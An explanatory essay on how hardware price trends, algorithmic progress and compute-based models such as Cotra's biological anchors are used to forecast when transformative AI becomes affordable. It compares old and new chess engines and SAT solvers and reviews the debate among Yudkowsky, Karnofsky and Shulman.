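If computation keeps getting cheaper, somebody with a very long job may finish sooner by waiting for a faster machine. Suppose the job takes W years on the best machine the buyer can afford now, and the speed available for the same money grows continuously at rate g, so that after s years it is e^(gs) times higher. A buyer who waits s years and then starts will finish after

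T(s) = s + W × e^(−gs)

years. The slope of this curve at s = 0 is 1 − gW. If W is at most 1/g, any delay makes the job finish later, and the buyer should start at once. If W is longer, the best plan is to wait ln(gW)/g years, at which point the job will take exactly 1/g.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked this out in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, written in 1999 at an observatory in Arizona. They wrote the paper in two days and partly as a joke, but the mathematics is correct. They assumed that speed doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. If a job would take 41.2 months on current hardware, it is better to wait a year, which the researchers have free, and then start it on faster hardware. The job then takes 26 months and finishes more than three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

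Waiting for faster hardware can save a great deal of time on very long jobs. The PDP-10 that Moravec used in 1976 would have needed about 14,000 years to train AlexNet. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, somebody who already had the program and the pictures should have waited until 1995 and would have finished in 1997. AlexNet appeared in 2012, so on this calculation hardware did not hold it up for the last fifteen years. Nobody had a big enough collection of labelled pictures before about 2009, and few researchers expected such a large network to work.

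A one-year run is worth starting now only if g is at most 1, which means that speed for the same money grows by no more than a factor of e, about 2.7, a year. GPU price-performance alone grows about 1.4-fold a year, so by that measure runs of up to three years are worth starting, and a year on a supercomputer is well within the limit. If better methods also speed up the work, so that a dollar buys 13 times as much of a given result each year, the limit falls to about five months. A one-year job would then finish soonest, about nine months from now, if its owner waited four and a half months to start it.

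This weakens Lumifer's argument further. Even if existing methods could do a task in a year on the largest supercomputer, and somebody had the money, a sensible buyer might decide to wait. The fact that nobody has done it would then be poor evidence that it can't be done.

The rule has weaknesses too. It treats progress as automatic, but better methods come partly from people who ran the expensive version and learned from it, so progress would slow if every laboratory waited. The rule also gives no value to being early. OpenAI could have got its ARC-AGI-1 result for a few percent of what it paid by waiting a year or so, but it would not have been the first.

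Renting also changes the calculation. If a job can be split up, a customer can rent twice as many chips for half as long at the same price, and so doesn't have to accept a long run. The rule applies most strictly to machines that people buy and to work whose steps must be done in order.

Training a large model is an expensive job of this kind, and in 2022 Epoch AI's *The longest training run* applied similar reasoning to it. A developer with a deadline must decide when to start. Starting early leaves more time but means using older chips and methods. A run of length L that ends at the deadline delivers computation in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g, the same limit as before. With hardware progress alone, the paper puts the limit at 3.55 years. Including better algorithms and growing budgets lowers it to less than 1.2 years if the developer can upgrade the hardware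 during the run, and probably to less than three months otherwise.

In a 2025 follow-up, Epoch AI compared an updated limit with the training times of 38 models released after 2020. Training runs had been getting longer, and Epoch AI concluded that this trend would probably stop by around 2027.

Developers may not think in these terms. The LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on real training runs and argued against it. One defender of the model replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The defender still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at the recent pace. On that view, we shouldn't expect any developer to run the training test for much more than a year.

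### Tasks without a price

The formula needs a value for C, which nobody knows for many tasks. The price studies can't supply it, because they only measure how fast the price of reaching a score falls after some model has reached it. We can't infer from trends in token prices whether GPT-6 Astra would need $10,000, $10 billion or more money than exists to settle one of the Erdős conjectures on which it failed.

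The reply also depends on tasks first becoming possible at a huge price and then getting cheap. Some tasks have skipped the expensive stage. Astra settled Erdős's question from 1931 for $405 in one attempt. As far as anyone knows, no earlier model could have done so even for a billion dollars, though nobody has tried. Before Astra, the relevant forecast was when somebody would train a model that could find such a proof. Falling prices had little effect on that date, except by making training cheaper.

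For any finite C, however, the formula produces a date, though some of these dates are absurd. Perfect chess by exhaustive search would take over a trillion supercomputer-years, or about $2 × 10^22 in rent. At r = 1.4, its price reaches $1,000 in about 130 years. A dollar would then have to buy 2 × 10^19 times as much computation as it does today, and nobody knows how to build hardware that cheap. *Simulations* (2012), an essay on the pitfalls of computer simulation, gives a version of the waiting rule and then warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A forecast is much safer if it relies on the trend lasting six more years rather than forty.

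Finally, cheaper computation reduces only a project's computing costs. A reader called Mira commented under Roodman and Bye's article that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result before anyone relies on it. She expected these costs to fall much more slowly. Suppose the research programme in biology costs $1 billion today, and $1 million of that goes on laboratory work that no AI can make cheaper. Even if computation were free, the programme would still cost $1 million.

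## How much better programs are worth, measured against faster machines

The price studies could only estimate how much of the fall in prices came from faster chips and how much from better methods. Researchers can separate the two more directly by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Running an old program on a new machine is also a small version of the run test.

### Christiano's two matches

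In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment of this kind with chess programs. He described the experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He hoped to learn how much AI would improve if far more research effort went into software. Chess isn't much like future AI, but it has a long history and a clear measure of success.

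The experiment needs an old program and a new one, each among the best of its time, and a typical machine from each period. In one match, the old program plays on the old machine, and the experimenter finds the least computation the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program plays on the new machine, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old program needs to play equally well.

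In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program might beat the old one with only 1% of the old machine's computation, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's computation to compete. The better program would be worth a factor of 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second.

The two factors differ because programmers write for the machines they have. Someone writing a chess program in 1995 had no way to test what it would do with a thousand times more computation, and little reason to care. The factor of 100 is the improvement on the kind of machine the old program was written for. The other match also reflects the new program's better use of a big machine. Christiano warned that the factor of 100 could understate progress in software, because hardly anyone still tries to write better programs for tiny computers.

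Suppose the old machine does one unit of computation per move and the new machine does 1,000. The new program equals the old one's original standard with 0.01 units, and with 1,000 units it plays at a level that the old program reaches only with 10 million. Between these two levels, the new program's computation grows by five orders of magnitude and the old program's by seven. If the relation between them is a smooth power law, it is

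C_old ≈ 630 × C_new^1.4,

so each tenfold increase for the new program is worth a 25-fold increase for the old one. The new program's advantage, C_old / C_new, keeps growing as the machines get bigger. To say how many times better the new program is, we have to say at what level of play.

Christiano also wanted to keep the new program from benefiting from later hardware. It should use only the old machine's memory, and no opening books, endgame tables or learned rules of thumb that took more computation to produce than anyone could have run at the time.

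### Old and new chess programs

The usual measure of strength in chess is the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and a player 400 points above should score about 91%.

A LessWrong user called hippke had already run something close to Christiano's first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, posted in 2020, he simulated 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, and used old speed tests to work out which machines could have examined that many.

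Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. Its rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when it was limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could execute 70 million per second. With the right program, a home computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips.

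Three years understates the value of the better program, because Deep Blue was a supercomputer and the 486 was not. hippke compared Stockfish 8 with the best home-computer programs of each year and found it was at most slightly more than ten years ahead, or two to three orders of magnitude in computation. This is an example of a hardware overhang, which is computing power already in place beyond what a newly discovered method needs. The lead shrank on even slower machines, because no program can do much with so little computation.

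The experiment probably overstates the new program's advantage. hippke kept the memory constant, though a 1994 machine would have had much less than a modern one. Stockfish's developers had also tuned it with enormous numbers of test games on modern computers, so some of its strength on a 486 would have come from later hardware.

Extra computation adds less and less playing strength in chess. In the comments on Christiano's post, hippke wrote that doubling it adds about 300 points on a very slow machine but only about 30 after ten more doublings. In other people's tests of another program, Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from two million to four million added 79. An old program that has reached the point where doublings add little therefore needs a great deal more computation to close the last few points of the gap with a new one.

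Christiano's other match was harder to run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke used Rebel 6, from a family of programs that won the computer world championship in 1992. On a modern machine, it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. By the Elo formula, the gap is probably more than a thousand points, but the result doesn't show how much computation Rebel would need to catch up.

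He got a usable answer by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Good home processors became only eight times faster over the same period, so the older version would still have lost on a new machine. With eight times the computation, the older version gained 189 points.

hippke concluded that faster machines explain 30% to 50% of the progress in those eight years. He got this range by dividing 189 by the gap between the two versions, which was 631 points when Stockfish played itself and 379 on a list that includes many other programs. But those gaps are between programs on similar machines, so the gain from hardware should come on top of them. It is simpler to count doublings. Better software was worth five doublings of computation and better hardware three, which puts hardware's share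 at about 38%. This is within his range, although he tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

Neural networks make the comparison harder. A reader of Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a neural network Go program. On a single processor core, with almost no search, it plays at about the level of a strong amateur. The reader wrote that programs from before neural networks can't do this even on large computing clusters. KataGo would win Christiano's first match with very little computation, but nobody could have trained its network on the old machines. The reader therefore gave most of the credit to modern hardware, which had made neural networks practical.

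A match that counts only the computation used during play can overstate how much of a program's strength comes from better software, when much of it comes from computation used in training. Neural networks also aren't always better on old machines. hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess program, would reach about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 would reach the same level with half the computation.

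### Old and new SAT solvers

SAT is a puzzle about on-off switches. A program called a solver gets a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off", and has to find a setting of the switches that satisfies all of them or show that none exists. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs. The worst cases take exponential time, but many practical problems have a structure that a good solver can exploit.

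In the early 1990s, the leading solvers set one switch at a time, worked out the consequences, and went back when they met a contradiction. Around the year 2000, solvers that learn from contradictions replaced them. When such a solver meets a contradiction, it works out which combination of choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination from then on.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three old solvers and three new ones on a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. They allowed 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each solver finished:

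| Solver | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers finished 94 problems on the old machine, and the old solvers finished 80 on the new one. Both groups reach 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group finished. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

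In their tests, the gains from better solvers and faster machines also depended on each other. The old solvers on the old machine averaged 53 problems. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Some of the extra gain may come from the choice of problems, since most are ones that a modern solver can finish on a modern machine. But we would also expect it if programmers adapt their solvers to the machines they use. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, did best on the new machine but finished fewer problems on the old one than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its design and tuning suit modern hardware.

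Some old programs gained a lot from the faster machine and others gained almost nothing. The number of problems solved rose from 37 to 93 for siege, but only from 73 to 76 for Grasp. A solver that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the pre-learning style went from six to four, a drop that probably means nothing. The faster machine helped Knuth's solver only when a second program simplified each problem first; with that help, it went from four to 45.

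The experiment is a limited test of hardware. Both machines had the same memory limit, which may have held Grasp back. The solvers were also sequential, so they did not use the many processor cores that account for much of the hardware progress since about 2005. A supercomputer would add far more speed than the move from 1999 to 2019 hardware did here, although an old sequential solver could use very little of it.

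In an earlier survey, from 2013, Katja Grace found a similar balance across Boolean satisfiability (SAT), chess, Go, physics simulation, factoring and mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem. She estimated that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that she considered these figures optimistic, partly because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

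### Neural networks: from 1.7 to 60 times a year

For neural networks, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed to train a network to a given standard falls.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to train a network to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 it took 1/44 of the original amount, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. With 2019 methods, Moravec's PDP-10 would have needed about 300 years to train a network to that level, instead of 14,000. Like Christiano's first match, this measurement holds performance at the old program's level, so it leaves out any further advantage the new methods have at larger scales. A later study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu included larger image-recognition networks and found that better methods doubled effective compute every nine months, a 2.5-fold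 increase each year.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They fitted a formula in which the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good ones. But the laboratories with the best methods often had the most computation too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could greatly raise or lower the estimate, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

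Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach with newer models. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that a model's ability depends on its training computation F as

ability = k × ln F + b,

where k is the benefit from more computation and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply F by exp(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

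The sixfold-a-year figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Meta's Llama 2 models give fourfold a year and its Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also calculated progress among the models with the best methods for their date, which need not be the most capable models, and got ninefold.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each of a series of scores on a general index of ability. From 2023 to 2025, the computation used in that run fell 16-fold a year at the median score, or about 60-fold on an average that gives more weight to scores with better data. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The post's author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with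 an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

MIRI's estimate is about catching up, which is often easier than being first. A company that wants to match last year's best model knows that the result is possible and can train its own model on the older one's answers. Ho and his co-authors excluded models trained in this way from their main estimate, while MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice is right for measuring how much computation it takes to copy an ability. But its estimate is too high as a measure of how far better methods would improve the best model without more computation, because no better model exists yet to copy.

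Models that take less computation to train can also cost more to run. As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, did better on the tests and took about a tenth of the training computation, a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before answering, so its answers cost more than those of the larger model it replaced.

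Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, criticised MIRI's estimate in the comments. He first blamed the high figure on two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation, but withdrew this when a recalculation without them still gave 16-fold at the median and 44-fold on the weighted average. His other objections are harder to answer. Newer models have more practice at the kind of questions in the tests, and choices that shouldn't matter much change the result a lot. Still, he agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and his forecast for the year to September 2026 was close to that of the post's author. Shah expected the computation needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold, and the author expected 20-fold.

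| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | General ability of leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Smallest training run to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

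Much of the spread comes from what each estimate counts. The 2024 study covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, which has improved very quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

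Its author, who also worked on some of the estimates, finds one implication hard to believe. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs are quite similar. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, since developers now select and clean their texts carefully and have other models write some of them. In one early case, researchers trained a small model on a larger one's outputs and kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. If he is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and some of it depends on a bigger model already existing.

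### Gains that grow with scale

The other possible explanation is that some improvements are worth more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by putting old methods back into small modern language models. By the 2024 estimate, language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But most of the changes they tested were worth less than a factor of two, and the measured improvement from the whole set, including the change of network design, was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7-fold, so the gains overlapped.

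The important change was the switch in design from the LSTM (long short-term memory) to the transformer. The LSTM, previously the standard network for language, reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach's group trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a low standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

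Prediction error usually falls towards some minimum as training computation C grows, and the part above the minimum is roughly a / C^α, where a and α depend on the method. If the old method has the exponent α and the new one has a larger exponent β, then setting the two errors equal gives

C_old = constant × C_new^(β/α).

This has the same form as the chess example above. The new method's advantage is C_old / C_new, which grows as C_new^(β/α − 1). The advantage is the same at every scale, and can be expressed as a single number, only if the two exponents are equal.

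Gundlach's group extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and enlarging the network and its training text in equal proportion gives another 3.7-fold. Adding the improvements that don't depend on scale brings the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Small improvements alone could not come this close to the earlier figure of 22,000. But in a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research would give about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of faster hardware.

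A single method whose advantage grows with scale can also look like a steady stream of inventions. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year even if nobody improves the transformer. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, the same series of models stays twice as efficient from year to year, so its measured progress is zero. Forecasts that treat algorithmic progress as a fixed yearly multiplier, whatever happens to computation, may be counting the effect of bigger machines as new ideas.

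The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves are extrapolated several orders of magnitude beyond that, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. Few people have studied how LSTMs behave at scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also points out that models kept improving over a recent year in which training computation barely grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

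*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple extreme case why the distinction matters. The usual assumption is that capability equals effective compute, A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to use them. If T is 10 and A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability stays at 100. If T then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million. Real methods are probably somewhere between the two formulas. The paper adds that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales precisely because they expected larger machines. Christiano suspected the same of chess programmers.

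### When more hardware can replace a better program

More hardware can replace a better program if the old program keeps improving with more computation and can get enough of it. Stockfish 3 can match Stockfish 13 with 32 times the computation, and home processors would become that much faster in about 13 years at the pace hippke measured. A developer in 2017 could also have matched a small transformer by giving an LSTM more computation. In such cases it makes little practical difference whether progress comes from a faster machine or a more efficient program.

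The higher the performance to be matched, the larger the multiple of computation an older program needs. If the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation at the rate Gundlach's group calculated, it is several hundred thousandfold at 10^28 FLOP, and an LSTM would need several hundred thousand years on Colossus 2 to match a transformer trained there for one year. This goes far beyond what the experiments can support, so the number may be badly wrong. But if the trend holds even roughly, the task is limited by software for someone who has only the LSTM, and by hardware once they have the transformer. An LSTM also has to read each text in order, which makes it much harder to spread over a million chips, and a FLOP count doesn't include this difficulty.

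With some methods, even unlimited computation would not be enough. For example, a language model that predicts each word from only the four words before it will improve up to a point with more text and computation, but it can never use a name that appeared a page earlier. Its error levels off above a transformer's, so no value of C_old makes the two equal. A yearly multiplier measured on easier texts would not reflect this limit.

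Better programs also have limits as substitutes for hardware. A neural network has to fit in the machine's memory to run, and hippke remarked that no algorithm will let an Atari drive a car.

Small experiments don't reliably distinguish these cases. If the ratio between two methods stays the same over several orders of magnitude of computation, a developer has some reason to expect it to hold slightly beyond that range. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI article by University of Chicago researchers, concludes from past cases that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and to demonstrate their value. A new method might even do worse than the old one on a small machine and better on a large one, and a developer with only the small machine would probably discard it.

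## From a compute requirement to a date

If existing training methods would produce transformative AI with enough computation, a forecaster needs to estimate how much computation it would take and when a developer will be able to afford it. Cotra (2020) made the best-known forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years for the engineering.

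By her definition, "transformative" AI had to be able to raise world economic growth from 2% or 3% a year to 20% or 30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

### How much computation?

Nobody has trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Three of her six anchors assume a neural network that uses ten times as much, because engineers in 2020 probably couldn't match the brain's design, and that has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The computation needed to train it is

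F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of thinking, H is the horizon and N is the number of practice rounds. The horizon is how long the model has to act before it can tell how well it did. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. N grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

In the medium-horizon anchor, H is typically about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Cotra's median for this anchor corresponds to roughly 10^14 practice rounds:

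10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The table shows the median for each anchor and the probability she gave it:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 10,000 times the computation that a brain does between birth and age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
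| Genome | The same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

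The other 10% covers the possibility that the methods of 2020 would need even more computation than evolution did. Cotra assumed that in this case nobody would build transformative AI this century.

Her overall median is near 10^35 FLOP, or about ten million years on Colossus 2. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, thinks this is far too high. By her median, anyone with only one supercomputer-year needed better software to build transformative AI, while hardware was the limit for those who could wait for 10^35 FLOP.

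Lumifer's argument about a billion dollars of hardware also appears in the model, as an adjustment to the probabilities. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, so she ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability but hardly affected the anchors with larger requirements.

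The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, called the use of several anchors pragmatic and humble. But he objected that they contradict one another and that simply mixing them throws away useful information.

### When could somebody afford it?

Readers can turn the medium-horizon anchor into a date by hand. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the anchor's compute requirement every two years. She capped the total improvement at three orders of magnitude, so the requirement stops falling at 3 × 10^31 FLOP around 2040.

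*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out most of the other inputs. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Spending would double every two years until about 2040, then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's output, which would grow 3% a year. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025.

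Multiplying spending by the computation a dollar buys gives the largest affordable training run:

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

So if the medium-horizon median is right, somebody can afford the training run in about 2044. The same steps give about 2035 for the short horizon, 2063 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. The evolution requirement is ten billion times the short-horizon one, but its date is only 43 years later, or about four years for each order of magnitude. The growth rates matter more, because errors in them compound every year.

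Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Other plausible inputs change these dates a lot. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's own conservative inputs gave a 2% chance by 2036 and a median of 2090, while her aggressive ones gave 45% by 2036. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about several of the same quantities. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and also got a median of about 2090, mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in the version of Cotra's model that Hadshar used. They also expected the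 most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023.

Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. So people using the same model, and in some cases the same compute requirements, got medians 60 years apart.

### Moravec's 1988 forecast

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that forecasters had tried Cotra's approach before and that it had never worked. The essay, written as a dialogue, begins with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec had estimated from the retina that a human brain does about 10^13 operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008. Yudkowsky reads the book as predicting that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, and it did not.

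Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power people with that knowledge need to build one. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but he knew almost nothing about how much would be needed. Yudkowsky offered a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would be in danger, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is now.

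Cotra had tried to allow for this ignorance by spreading her probabilities over about twenty orders of magnitude. But her range is for the compute that 2020 methods would need. Yudkowsky expected people to build AGI by some other method, whose compute requirement might have nothing to do with brains.

He was confident that a well-designed mind could use less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once where a chip could do many of them one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. He also estimated that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires. These are good reasons to think a more efficient method exists, but we can't use them to predict when anyone will find it.

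Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's estimate of past progress in algorithms, which relied mainly on the 44-fold gain in image recognition that Hernandez and Brown measured. He argued that if algorithms had improved only about fiftyfold, the methods from before deep learning should match the results of 2021 when given fifty times the computation, which they plainly could not. In the discussion that followed, another participant gave similar examples, such as whether ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could at any size compete with GPT-3.

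This is a strong objection to using a multiplier measured at AlexNet's level for every level of performance. If the methods of 2020 would stop improving before they reached transformative AI, no amount of computation would be enough, and the requirement Cotra tried to estimate would not exist. She allowed for this by giving a 10% probability to requirements beyond evolution's. Yudkowsky thought it much more likely. He suspected that larger GPTs would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

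### A bound or a best guess?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the model's purpose. His post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the calculation limits how late transformative AI is likely to be. It estimates when one very expensive route will become affordable. By then, somebody may have taken that route or found a cheaper one. A cheaper route would bring the date forward, so the forecaster can set the limit without knowing what that route is.

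The reasoning is sound if the compute-heavy route works, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would. Karnofsky thought that a design close to GPT's probably would work, given enormous computation and decades to develop better training tasks. They agreed on most of the logic, but not on whether the methods of 2020 pass the training test.

Affordable computation may not be enough either. Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that developers also have to find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task. The medium-horizon anchor needs about 10^14 practice rounds of nine hours each. A computer can run the tests for programming, but nobody could carry out 10^14 biology experiments.

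Treating the model as a bound makes it harder to refute. If it implies only that AI will probably arrive by the 2050s, AI in 2028 would be consistent with it, but the model would have been little help to anyone deciding in 2020 whether to prepare for 2028. Cotra instead treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected it to be too early in the near term, because data and safety testing might hold developers back, and too late after several decades, because somebody would probably have found another route by then.

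Yudkowsky also noted that the median was 30 years away, which matched the writer Charles Platt's joke that AI is always forecast to be 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit this pattern closely, and that his own median was 40 years away.

Carl Shulman thought Yudkowsky had also been unfair to Moravec. In Shulman's view, Moravec expected human-level AI at about the time when human-level computing power became cheap enough for ordinary research. Moravec's book supports this reading. In it, he predicted that a computer with the power of a brain would be available for $10 million before 2010, but not for $1,000 until 2030. A passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028. Researchers can't do much with a computer that only a few laboratories can afford, just as Moravec couldn't develop a vision program quickly on a PDP-10.

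Shulman granted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, partly because chips had improved more slowly than Moravec expected. But the AI boom had come at about the level of computing power Moravec thought important. Shulman also argued that forecasters should focus mostly on computation because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. So AI is more likely to arrive in a year when computation is growing quickly than in one when it is growing slowly.

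Moravec's forecast looks better on this reading, but less precise. If "human-level AI" can arrive at any time between the first supercomputer with the power of a brain and the first cheap computer with that power, the forecast covers at least twenty years.

### Why the forecast now looks late

Alexander looked back at Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thought she had been right about most of what her critics disputed. Larger training runs had kept producing better models, and companies had spent about as much as she predicted. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, since by 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

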